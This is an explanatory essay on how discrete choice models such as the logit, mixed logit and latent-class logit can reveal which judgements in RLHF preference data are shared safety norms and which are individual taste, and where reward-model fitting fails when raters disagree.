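# Separating shared safety norms from individual taste in preference data with discrete choice models

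## What would a shared safety norm look like in comparison data?

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how people pick one option from a small set, such as whether to take the train or the car. Economists use them to estimate how much each feature of an option affects people's decisions. Companies that train language models use the simplest of these models, usually under another name, because part of the training depends on people choosing between responses. Those people disagree about many things, such as how long an answer should be, but presumably hardly any of them want a chatbot to help a stranger poison someone. A developer might well want to hold that judgement fixed for every user while letting answer length vary. To do that, the developer has to know which judgements people share, and often has little evidence except their choices.

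### How choices train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on good answers that people have written, and afterwards collect comparisons, in which a person, called a rater, sees a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In an example from PRISM, a dataset of such feedback, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa response, but it is more accurate, longer and more careful than the other, so the choice alone doesn't show which of these differences the rater cared about.

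Developers like comparisons because people find them easy to make. Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as safety or politeness are hard to capture in a single correct answer. But most people can say which of two responses is better, even if they couldn't write an ideal one.

The developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, to the comparisons. It is often a copy of a language model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, which serves as a response's score. The developers adjust the reward model until the responses raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the separate reward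 model, but the best known of them, direct preference optimization, keeps the same assumption about how choices arise.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the typical dataset as a list of triplets, each made up of a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. The information in such a list amounts to the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt. The triplets don't record who made each choice.

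### Utility, attributes and noise

Inferring scores from choices requires a theory of how people choose, and the standard one is random utility. In this theory, each option's utility for a person is a weighted sum of its attributes plus noise, and the person picks the option with the higher utility. An attribute is a measurable feature of an option, such as how long a journey takes or how harmful a response is. Its weight, or coefficient, is how much a one-unit change in the attribute changes utility.

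Take responses that differ in just two attributes, harm avoidance (higher means safer) and style (higher means, say, warmer and more expansive). Leaving out the noise, a response has the utility

u = (harm weight × harm avoidance) + (style weight × style).

A rater picks response A over response B when the advantage of A in utility is larger than whatever the noise adds in favour of B. The usual assumption is that the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as the route to the logit model. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A is then

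P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

Economists call this model the binary logit. In machine learning it is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who formalised it in 1952, although *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on the "playing strengths" of competitors. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, states that the usual reward-model formula is a binary logit. If the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' attributes.

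A rater with a harm weight of 2 and a style weight of 1 compares two responses, one of which is a unit safer. If the two match in style, the gap in utility is 2 and the rater picks the safer response 88% of the time. If the less safe response is better in style by one unit, that figure falls to 73%. It falls to 50% at two units and 27% at three. The ratio of the weights is 2 to 1, so for this rater one unit of safety offsets two units of style.

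Only differences in utility enter the formula. Adding 5 to every score changes no choice probability, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Any attribute on which the two responses tie also drops out, so comparisons between equally safe responses contain no information about anybody's harm weight, however many are collected. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that binary choices determine only the gap in utility divided by the size of the noise, so a weight of 2 is measured relative to how erratically the rater chooses.

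The 88% could be a share of people or the rate at which one person makes a choice. In the account above, it is how often one person with fixed weights would choose the safer response if asked repeatedly. The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned the logit into a tool for forecasting travel, recalled in Access Magazine that he started from a population with differing tastes. Faced with the same options, people choose differently, and the attributes of the options determine the point in the distribution of tastes where people switch. On that account, a choice probability is a share of people. So 88% could describe a hundred raters who each choose the safer response 88% of the time, or 88 who always choose it and 12 who never do. The formula fits both cases, but they have very different implications for whether the raters share a safety norm.

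McFadden's best-known test of the method shows that a model can predict choices very well even when some of its weights are wrong. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and in 1975 the figure was 6.2%. But McFadden conceded that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus, and these errors evidently offset each other in the total. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to establish a shared norm, because a claim about a shared norm is a claim about the model's weights.

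Safety is also harder to measure in real responses than "one unit safer" suggests. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared chosen and rejected responses in preference data and found that more toxic responses were more likely to be rejected, though the two groups overlapped heavily. Chosen responses were slightly warmer in tone. Refusals made up 72–73% of both groups, so refusal is a poor proxy for harm avoidance. People also disagree about what counts as harm. *PluriHarms* (2026) regressed people's harm ratings on features of the prompts, with a separate baseline for each person. Direct dangers such as self-harm or crime were associated with higher ratings, and more diffuse ones such as social harm with lower ratings. The features explained about 27% of the variation, leaving much of it to individual differences and chance.

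A trained reward model's style weights are not a reliable guide to people's style weights. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, the class that includes reward models, on pairs that isolate one stylistic feature at a time. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

### Four things a shared norm could be

Suppose somebody says that people share a norm against harmful responses. In terms of weights, that could mean at least four things.

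A shared norm could mean a *common weight*, where everyone's harm weight is 2, whatever they think of style. This assumes a lot of agreement among raters but implies rather little about safety. The rater above has this weight, and three units of style were enough to reverse that rater's choice most of the time.

A *common sign* requires less agreement, because everyone's harm weight is positive but the sizes differ. Raters with weights of 1.2 and 5 both lean towards the safer of two responses that match in style, the first 77% of the time and the second 99%. This corresponds to unanimity in voting theory, which Rawat formalises as Pareto optimality: if every voter ranks one candidate above another, the combined ranking must do so as well. The raters can still disagree when the responses differ in style. If the less safe response is three units better in style and both raters have a style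 weight of 1, the rater with a harm weight of 5 still favours the safer response, but the rater with a harm weight of 1.2 favours the less safe one.

A *hard constraint* is a rule that a person will not break for any gain in other attributes. No finite weight can represent it, because a large enough improvement in style would outweigh the harm. A hard constraint is probably the closest of the four to what people ordinarily mean by a norm. Raters can share one even if their weights on milder harms have opposite signs. For example, suppose no rater accepts working instructions for a weapon, however well written. Among mild responses, half of the raters have a harm weight of 1, and the other half have a weight of −0.5 because they find extra caution preachy. When two mild responses differ only by one unit of harm, the first half picks the safer one 73% of the time and the second half picks it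 38% of the time.

The last possibility is a *majority preference*, in which more than half of the raters prefer the safer response when style is equal, even if a minority prefers the less safe one. When style differs, the majority has to be recalculated for each pair, and it can disappear even if everyone has the same harm weight. Suppose all raters have a harm weight of 2, 60% have a style weight of 3, the rest have a style weight of zero, and the less safe response is one unit better in style. For the 60%, the utility gap is 2 − 3 = −1, so most raters lean towards the less safe response. The safer one still wins 51% of the choices because the other 40% have a gap of 2 and choose it more consistently, so a majority of choices does not imply a majority of raters.

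The table shows four populations that look alike in the simplest comparison. Every rater has a style weight of 1, except in the last row, where style makes no difference.

| Population | Safer response wins, style equal | Safer response wins, rival three units better in style | Meanings satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a harm weight of 2 | 88% | 27% | common weight, common sign, majority preference |
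| Half have a harm weight of 1.2, half of 5 | 88% | 51% | common sign, majority preference |
| Nine in ten have a harm weight of 3, one in ten of −1.2 | 88% | 45% | majority preference |
| Everyone refuses the less safe response, but clicks at random in 24% of comparisons | 88% | 88% | hard constraint, common sign, majority preference |

A developer could not tell these populations apart from the first column of figures alone, but would have good reason to treat them differently. A constraint that everyone holds might call for a filter instead of a score. In the third row, any single policy on harm conflicts with the preferences of a tenth of the raters.

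The second column of figures can show whether people share a harm weight only because the style weights are known. In the second row's population, people disagree about harm and agree about style. In another possible population, everyone has a harm weight of 2, but half of the raters ignore style and the other half give it a weight of about 1.27, so they agree about harm and disagree about style. Both populations give 88% in the first column and 51% in the second. Pairs that differ only in style would distinguish them. When the gap is one unit, raters choose the response with more style 73% of the time in the first population and 64% in the second. Whether the data reveal a common weight therefore depends on which pairs the developer showed, as well as on the people who judged them.

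Two extensions of the binary logit from economics seem suited to this problem. The random-coefficient logit lets weights differ from person to person, and the latent-class logit lets them differ from group to group. Liu and colleagues argue that before fitting a richer model, researchers must decide what to estimate when raters differ and work out the conditions under which sparse and conflicting comparisons determine it. For a safety norm, the candidates are a common weight, a common sign, a hard constraint and a majority preference. Which of these four can choice data establish?

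## What does a single reward model learn when raters disagree?

The standard method fits one score per response, so it cannot represent differences between raters. This does no harm when there is only one rater. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that a reward model fitted to enough of one rater's choices recovers that rater's preferences, provided the rater chooses according to the logit formula. They also warned that the method could have trouble with raters of diverse viewpoints. Researchers have since worked out fairly exactly what it recovers from a mixed population, and it is usually not the average of what the raters want.

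### A veto that loses

Take a prompt with a safe response and a risky one, and set everyone's utility for the safe response to zero. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer the risky response, with a utility of 1, perhaps because it is more helpful. The other 30% strongly reject it, with a utility of −10. The mean utility of the risky response is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3,

so on average the raters are much better off with the safe one. But the mild raters pick the risky response 73% of the time, and the firm raters practically never do. Its overall share is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005, or about 51%. A reward model fitted to these choices therefore scores the risky response above the safe one, by about 0.05.

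The example is one case of a two-type population that *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses to show how badly the standard fit can go wrong. A stronger objection wouldn't help the minority. At a utility of −10, they already choose the safe response almost every time, so their choices would look the same at −1,000, even though mean utility would fall to about −299. However strongly they object, they need to make up about 32% of the raters to win this comparison. If mean utility decided it, 9% would be enough at −10.

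The score does not show that raters disagree. Nearly a third of them would almost never accept the risky response, but a developer who saw a gap of 0.05 would naturally conclude that raters hardly care which response they get.

### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when there are more than two responses, a reward model fitted to a mixed population ranks them by Borda count. This old voting rule scores each response by its average probability of beating another candidate. The paper was the first to apply the result to language model training, and it also tested a remedy on jailbreak prompts. The mathematics is much older, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key step back to Zermelo.

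Fitting adjusts each response's score until the predicted share of comparisons it wins equals the actual share. The predicted share rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must get a higher score. This argument assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted score for every response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by mean utility if raters' deviations from the mean are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each response. This condition is not very plausible for safety, because people who agree about a cake recipe may disagree sharply about instructions for picking a lock.

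When Borda count and mean utility rank responses differently, Borda count tends to favour responses that many raters find acceptable over responses that some raters love. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one type of rater strongly favours long summaries, an equally common type strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, and medium ones have a mean of 1. Medium summaries still win under Borda count because they beat each of the other two 50.3% of the time.

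A developer may want a compromise, but Borda count understates strong preferences, which is a problem for safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Those users would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

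The Borda ranking also depends on which responses the developer happened to show. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two types of rater and three responses where raising the frequency of the third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data doesn't fix this. To see how common such reversals might be, they estimated the utilities of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and calculated the Borda ranking of the answers under different sampling frequencies. The ranking could change for 20% of the questions, and the top answer could change for 136 of them. These were survey answers, not chatbot responses, so the 20% shouldn't be applied to preference data, but the result suggests that the reversals aren't confined to contrived examples.

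Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. This makes the result worse in the 70/30 example, because with enough votes the risky response's 51% becomes a clear win and the narrow margin is lost from the data.

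### Whose weights count for more?

The Borda result is about scores for whole responses and not about weights. Aouad and colleagues derived what happens to the weights when the reward is a weighted sum of attributes and the differences between paired responses follow a Gaussian distribution, the ordinary bell curve. Up to a common factor, the fitted weights are then

average over raters of (influence × the rater's own weights),

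where a rater's influence is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs, and p is that rater's probability of choosing the first response. The quantity p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when a rater is torn between the responses. It is close to zero when the rater is nearly certain. So the fit favours uncertain raters and discounts firm ones.

Suppose that pairs differ only in harm avoidance, with a standard deviation of one unit, and that 70% of raters have a harm weight of −1 and 30% have a harm weight of 10. The mean harm weight is 2.3. A mild rater's influence is about 0.207 and a firm rater's is about 0.039, so the weighted average is

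0.7 × 0.207 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.039 × 10 ≈ −0.03.

The fitted harm weight is slightly negative, at about −0.1. Training a language model on this reward would push it slightly towards harm, even though the population's average harm weight is clearly positive.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the firmest raters are ignored in the limit. That seems too strong, even under their own assumptions. A rater's influence shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the rater's weight, so influence multiplied by weight levels off at about 0.4 instead of falling to zero. Firm raters still affect the fitted weight, but however strongly they feel, each can pull it at most about twice as hard as a rater with a weight of 1.

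The fit can also produce a preference that the average rater doesn't have. Suppose half the raters have a harm weight of 2 and a style weight of −1, and the other half have a harm weight of 0 and a style weight of 1. The mean style weight is zero, but the fitted style weight is about 0.23 times the fitted harm weight. The first group has stronger preferences overall and therefore less influence, so it doesn't fully offset the second group's taste for style. Aouad and colleagues used these numbers to show that the standard fit can be biased even when raters are spread evenly around the mean.

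According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the standard fit converges to the wrong target when some raters pay more attention than others, even if all raters want the same things and the data are unlimited.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy that needs very little change to existing training code. The standard method fits the probability of each choice. Their sign estimator instead chooses the reward function whose higher-scoring response matches the rater's choice as often as possible. The best prediction is therefore the same whether a response wins 51% or 99% of the time.

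Pairwise win rates recover the ranking by mean utility if raters' utilities are symmetric around the mean. Suppose two responses have the same mean utility. Then every rater who favours the first by some amount has a counterpart who favours the second by the same amount, and between them they pick each response half of the time. If the mean shifts towards the first response, its win rate rises above one half. The response that wins more than half of the comparisons therefore has the higher mean utility. Normally distributed weights, which economists often assume in the random-coefficient logit, satisfy the symmetry condition.

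To test the method, Aouad and colleagues simulated raters. They took 200 "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each twin would be to prefer one response over another. The 43,834 pairs came from a dataset about helpfulness. From these probabilities they computed each twin's weights, and so knew the true mean. They then measured the angle between the mean weights and the fitted ones. (In the harm-and-style example above, the angle is about 13 degrees.)

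| | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true mean weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true mean | 12% | 8% |
| Angle, with twelve times the variance between raters | 74° | 50° |
| Pairs ranked differently, with twelve times the variance | 18% | 11% |

The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts raters into two, three or five groups, even though that method used information about who made each choice. The simulated population did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption, which counts in the estimator's favour. The version of *The Sign Estimator* published in 2026 adds that the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately on real human feedback. Still, an error of 41 degrees is large. The twins were also fairly alike, with the probabilities of two twins differing by about 10 percentage points on a typical comparison, so this test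 of helpfulness contains little of the conflict that matters for safety.

The sign estimator fails in the 70/30 example. The risky response wins 51% of comparisons, so the estimator ranks it first. The symmetry assumption doesn't hold, because 70% of raters sit 3.3 units above the mean and 30% sit 7.7 units below it. It will also fail for almost any minority veto, because no equally large group has an equally strong preference in the other direction.

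The sign estimator does somewhat better when the same two groups judge pairs that differ in harm by varying amounts, as in the Gaussian case. On close calls, firm raters are still reliable while mild raters choose almost at random, which helps the firm side. The sign estimator gives harm avoidance a positive weight once firm raters exceed about 28% of the population, whereas the standard fit needs about 34%. But the mean weight is already positive at just over 9%, so if a fifth of the raters held a veto, the mean would be positive and neither method would give harm avoidance a positive weight.

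### Why no estimator can recover the average

A better estimator would not solve the problem in general, because very different populations can produce the same data. In the 70/30 population, the risky response wins 51% of the time. It would also win 51% of the time if every rater had a utility of about 0.05 for it. If each choice comes from a new, anonymous rater, the two datasets are statistically identical, yet the mean utility is −2.3 in the first population and 0.05 in the second. Any method that ranks the responses correctly by mean utility for one population will therefore rank them incorrectly for the other.

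Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an early version of this impossibility for raters who choose without noise. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice, including the logit, whenever there are at least two responses and two types of rater. They also showed that a broad class of estimators, including nearly every method used in practice, can't measure how much utilities vary between raters from anonymous choices. So a developer can't use these estimators to check whether the average hides a conflict between raters.

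Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, gave a lower bound on how much utility could be lost this way in the worst case. Their example has many responses, with utilities between 0 and 1. A small minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The majority gives the special response 0 and everything else a tiny positive utility. The group sizes balance so that every response beats every other exactly half of the time. The data then look like fair coin flips whichever response is the special one, so no method can do better than guess which it is.

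The loss depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose the largest possible utility gap corresponds to 10 logits, the same size as the objection in the 70/30 example. If the majority's tiny utility is 0.01, a minority of 4.8% balances the win rates, and the special response has five times the mean utility of any other. So even with unlimited data, no method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee more than about a fifth of the achievable mean utility. The standard method's guarantee is lower, and it drops further when developers keep the language model close to its starting point, as they normally do.

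Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that single comparisons can reveal whether an option's average win probability is above one half, but not always whether its average utility gap is above zero. The two can differ because the logit formula is nonlinear, so they propose asking the same rater more than once. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also finds that choices alone do not determine the average utility gap, and adds data on how long raters take to decide.

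Mean utility is a debatable target for a developer. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural one, because averages, weighted or unweighted, are the only way to combine raters' utilities that gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with the raters' choices. They concede that choosing a target is a social and political decision, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Averaging can also give a minority's veto too much power over safety norms, whereas the standard fit gives it too little. A hard constraint corresponds to an infinitely negative utility, so a single rater who holds one would determine the average for everybody.

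### What the comparisons do contain

Anonymous comparisons determine the win rates for pairs that raters have seen, and Pukdee and colleagues worked out when a single score can represent these rates exactly. Each response must have its own number, and the odds that one response beats another must equal the first's number divided by the second's. The odds therefore multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

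A mixed population generally breaks this rule. If the earlier raters, with harm weights of −1 and 10, compare three responses, each one unit riskier than the last, each riskier response beats the one before it 51.2% of the time. If odds multiplied, the riskiest response would beat the safest 52.4% of the time, but it wins 61.7%. The raters with a weight of 10 already reject the riskier response almost every time when the difference is one unit, so they can't reject it much more often when the difference is two. The raters with a weight of −1 choose the riskier response more often as the difference grows.

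Pukdee and colleagues show that when no single score fits, the standard method finds the closest approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the three pairs here are equally common, the fitted win rates are about 54% for one step and 59% for two, and both are wrong. So even anonymous data can contain evidence that one set of weights isn't enough. A model with two groups of raters, each with its own harm weight, would reproduce all three win rates.

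## How do choice models divide what is common from what varies?

The random-coefficient logit and the latent-class logit both replace the single set of weights with a distribution of weights across raters. In the random-coefficient logit, which many economists call the mixed logit, the distribution is continuous. For example, the weights on harm might follow a bell curve. In the latent-class logit, the distribution has only a few possible sets of weights, one for each group of raters. In both models, a weight is common if it has no spread across raters.

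McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that the random-coefficient logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, and they count the latent-class logit as a special case of the random-coefficient logit. The theorem does not show which distribution to choose, though, and McFadden and Train warn that the data may not determine the resulting model's parameters.

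### A continuous distribution of weights

Suppose a rater makes T choices. Write β for the rater's weights and Lₜ(β) for the logit probability of the option the rater picked in comparison t. For a known β, the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

P(choices | β) = L₁(β) × L₂(β) × … × L_T(β).

Nobody observes β, so the model averages this product over a distribution g. The parameters of g, such as its mean and variance, are the unknowns θ:

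P(choices | θ) = ∫ L₁(β) × … × L_T(β) g(β | θ) dβ.

This is one rater's likelihood. Summing its logarithm over all raters gives the log-likelihood, and maximum likelihood estimation finds the θ that maximizes it.

The product is inside the integral because a rater's weights stay the same across comparisons. A rater who has picked the less safe response twice probably has a low harm weight and is more likely than most to pick it again. In anonymous pairwise data, each integral contains only one L, so this link between choices is missing.

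The integral usually has no exact solution. *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (Revelt and Train, 1999) approximates it by simulation. For a trial value of θ, a computer draws many sets of weights from g, calculates the product of logits for each draw and averages the products. It then adjusts θ and repeats until the simulated log-likelihood stops rising.

Once g is estimated, Bayes' rule combines it with each person's choices to give a distribution for that person's own weights. Revelt and Train tested how informative this distribution is on simulated customers whose weights had a standard deviation of 1, using the true g. The estimate of a customer's weight was off by an average of 0.8 with no choices, about 0.72 after one choice, about 0.45 after ten and about 0.25 after fifty. They also studied 361 real households choosing between hypothetical electricity suppliers.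 Using a household's earlier choices raised the average probability that the model gave to the household's actual final choice from 35% to 50%, although the prediction got worse for more than a quarter of households.

Hierarchical Bayes is another way to estimate the same model. It starts with a prior distribution for the population's mean and variance. It then alternates between randomly drawing each rater's weights, given that rater's choices and the current population distribution, and randomly drawing a new population mean and variance, given all the raters' weights. After thousands of rounds, the collected draws show how uncertain each quantity is.

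The method pulls each person's estimated weights towards the population mean, and pulls harder when the person has made few choices. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, compared it with a pretrained prediction model on records of yogurt purchases. The pretrained model's advantage was largest for shoppers with 10 to 40 purchases, the range where Liu and Zhang say the pull most distorts estimates for unusual people. Unusual people are the ones who matter for a safety norm. If every rater's estimated harm weight is positive, that is rather weak evidence that the true weights are all positive, because the method may have pulled a few negative weights above zero.

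### A few classes of raters

In the latent-class logit, class c makes up a share s_c of raters, and everyone in it has the weights β_c. A rater's likelihood is a weighted sum over the C classes:

P(choices) = s₁ × P(choices | β₁) + … + s_C × P(choices | β_C),

where each P(choices | β_c) is the same product of logits as before. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, also let the shares depend on people's observed characteristics. They assume that a person's choices are independent once the class is known, and concede that this may be a strong assumption when somebody answers a series of survey questions in a row.

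Suppose 90% of raters have a harm weight of +2 and 10% have a harm weight of −2, and that the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of harm and nothing else. A rater from the majority picks the less safe response 11.9% of the time, and a rater from the minority picks it 88.1% of the time. If a rater picks it once, the chance that the rater belongs to the minority is

(0.10 × 0.881) / (0.10 × 0.881 + 0.90 × 0.119) ≈ 45%.

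So the rater is still more likely to belong to the majority, because its members occasionally make such choices too and outnumber the minority nine to one. If the rater makes more choices of this kind, the minority soon becomes the more likely group.

| Less safe choices | Probability for a majority rater | Probability for a minority rater | Chance of belonging to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
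| 1 out of 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 45% |
| 2 out of 2 | 1.4% | 77.6% | 86% |
| 3 out of 3 | 0.2% | 68.3% | 98% |
| 2 out of 3, in a given order | 1.3% | 9.2% | 45% |

In the last row, the safer choice exactly cancels one of the less safe ones.

The calculation takes the shares and weights as known. The usual way to estimate them is expectation-maximisation, which begins with a guess and repeats two steps:

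1. In the expectation step, it calculates every rater's class-membership probabilities from the current shares and weights, as in the table.
2. In the maximisation step, it sets each class's share to the average membership probability. It then refits each class's weights with a logit in which raters count in proportion to their membership. Someone with a 45% chance of being in the minority counts as 0.45 of a rater there and 0.55 of a rater in the majority.

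*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies the same two steps to raters of language models, with a separate language model for each class of raters.

Assigning each rater to their likelier class would undercount the minority. With three comparisons per rater, only those who chose the less safe response every time would be placed in it. The minority would then appear to be 7% of raters instead of 10%, and about a third of its actual members would be left out. Averaging the membership probabilities gives the correct 10%.

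The result also depends on the starting guess. Neither step can lower the likelihood, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and Greene and Hensher call good starting values crucial. If all classes start with identical weights, they never separate, because no choice is then evidence for one class over another.

### Writing a norm into the model

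A developer can encode a common harm weight in the random-coefficient logit by making it a single unknown number and giving only the style weight a distribution. In the latent-class logit, the developer sets the harm weight equal across classes and lets the style weight differ. The maximisation step then has to fit the classes jointly because they share a parameter. Chidambaram and colleagues mention the same option for their language models.

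The harm weight has the same sign for everyone only if its distribution stays on one side of zero or, in a model with classes, if it is positive in every class. A majority preference at equal style requires no such restriction, because the developer can check whether more than half of the estimated distribution lies above zero. Neither model can represent a hard constraint exactly, though a class with a very large harm weight comes close.

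Many published models include restrictions like these for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Revelt and Train gave all households the same price weight because, they explained, the model tends to be unstable when every weight varies, a fixed price weight makes willingness to pay easier to calculate, and no convenient distribution suits a weight that has to be negative. These reasons don't suggest that households care equally about price. Greene and Hensher assumed that drivers' travel-time weights all had the same sign, so no driver in their model could prefer a longer journey. They imposed this by giving the weights a triangular distribution running from zero to twice its mean.

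The normal distribution has the opposite problem. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, it implies that 2.3% of raters have a negative harm weight, even if no rater chooses that way.

It seems better to use the data to determine which weights vary and which stay fixed. *Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models* (2020) describes an algorithm that can do this. The more common approach is to fit the model with and without variation in one weight and compare the two fits.

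### Testing for zero variance

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. The model with a free variance always fits at least as well as the simpler one, so a better fit is evidence for it only if the improvement is larger than chance alone would usually produce. The standard cutoff for one extra parameter, 3.84, does not give a 5% false-positive rate when that parameter is a variance, because a variance cannot be negative and zero is the edge of its range.

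If all raters have the same harm weight, whether a rater picked the safer response in one comparison doesn't help predict whether they will in the next. If harm weights vary, a rater's choices resemble one another more than they would if the weights were the same. Even when the weights don't vary, chance makes a rater's choices slightly more alike than expected in about half of all samples and slightly less alike in the other half. When they are less alike, the best-fitting variance would be negative, but the estimate can't go below zero, so the two models fit equally well and the statistic is zero.

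Self and Liang (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Likelihood Ratio Tests*, proved that when a weight is common to everyone, the likelihood ratio statistic in large samples is zero half of the time and follows the textbook chi-squared distribution the other half. The correct 5% cut-off is therefore the textbook 10% cut-off, 2.71. A researcher who uses the textbook 5% cut-off, 3.84, will wrongly reject a common weight only 2.5% of the time, and so will miss some real variation.

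The 2.71 cutoff applies to testing one variance. Self and Liang show that testing two at once gives a more complicated mixture, which depends on how the two estimates are related. *MEGH* (2022), a paper on survival data, lists bootstrap, permutation and Bayesian tests as alternatives. In a bootstrap test, the researcher simulates many datasets from the model without variation to see how large the statistic gets.

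In the latent-class logit, the corresponding test is whether two classes have the same harm weight. The difference between two weights can be positive or negative, so zero isn't on a boundary and the critical value of 3.84 is correct. But this works only if the classes differ in something else, such as style. Otherwise, equal harm weights would make them a single class, and the test would amount to choosing the number of classes by comparing log-likelihoods, which Greene and Hensher warn against.

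### Why passing the test is not enough

A statistic below 2.71 means the data are compatible with a common weight, but they may also be compatible with a good deal of disagreement. If 1% of raters had a harm weight of −2, a random sample of 100 raters would include none of them 37% of the time, and no test on that sample could detect them.

An estimated variance of exactly zero isn't much stronger evidence that raters agree. In *Demand Estimation with High-Dimensional Consumer Demographics*, Li simulated shoppers whose weights varied and found that the estimated variances could fall to zero once the model included many personal characteristics, because the model overfitted and the characteristics absorbed the variation. A developer who adds dozens of facts about each rater could hide disagreement about harm in the same way.

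Assuming the wrong noise distribution can also hide variation. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) reports simulations in which tastes varied but the noise was skewed in the opposite direction from the noise a logit assumes. In some simulations, the random-coefficient logit fitted no better than a logit with fixed weights. This should not affect pairwise comparisons, because the difference between two such noise terms is logistic whichever way they are skewed. It could matter if raters chose among three or more responses.

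A developer who wants to claim that a weight is common therefore needs an upper bound on its variance. They decide beforehand how much variation would be harmless, then check that the data rule out anything larger. Standard software can make the data look more conclusive than they are. Ketz (2019), in *On asymptotic size distortions in the random coefficients logit model*, showed that the usual 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of a single random weight may contain the true value only 83.65% of the time, even in very large samples. Writing the model in terms of variances instead of standard deviations reduces the problem.

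Even a valid bound on the variance of harm weights can't rule out a small group of raters who don't care about harm at all. Suppose the mean weight is 2 and the data show that the standard deviation is at most 0.5. If the weights are normally distributed, at most about 3 raters in 100,000 have a negative one. But the mean and standard deviation would also be 2 and 0.5 if 5.9% of raters had a weight of zero and everyone else had a weight of 2.125.

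A claim about everyone therefore also needs a bound on the share of dissenters, and that bound depends mainly on the number of raters. Even if a developer knew the exact weights of 300 randomly chosen raters, and all of them were positive, up to 1% of the population could still dissent at 95% confidence.

### Which model suits a safety norm?

Greene and Hensher compared the two models on a survey of 274 New Zealand drivers, who each chose 16 times among three hypothetical roads. Both models fitted much better than a logit with one set of weights. The log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit, was −4,095 for that logit, −3,595 for the random-coefficient logit and −3,533 for a latent-class logit with three classes. The latent-class model had 23 parameters, however, and the random-coefficient model had 7. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, favours the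 latent-class model if the sample size is the number of drivers and the random-coefficient model if it is the number of choices.

The models' estimates of what drivers wanted differed much more. On two-lane roads, the random-coefficient logit put the average value of an hour saved at 7.36 New Zealand dollars. The latent class model's three classes had values of 1.26, 3.39 and 7.33 dollars, which average about 3.60 when weighted by class size. Greene and Hensher declined to say which model was better. For a developer, the equivalent of the value of time is how much style offsets a unit of harm, and a twofold difference in that number could easily change which response a reward model scores higher.

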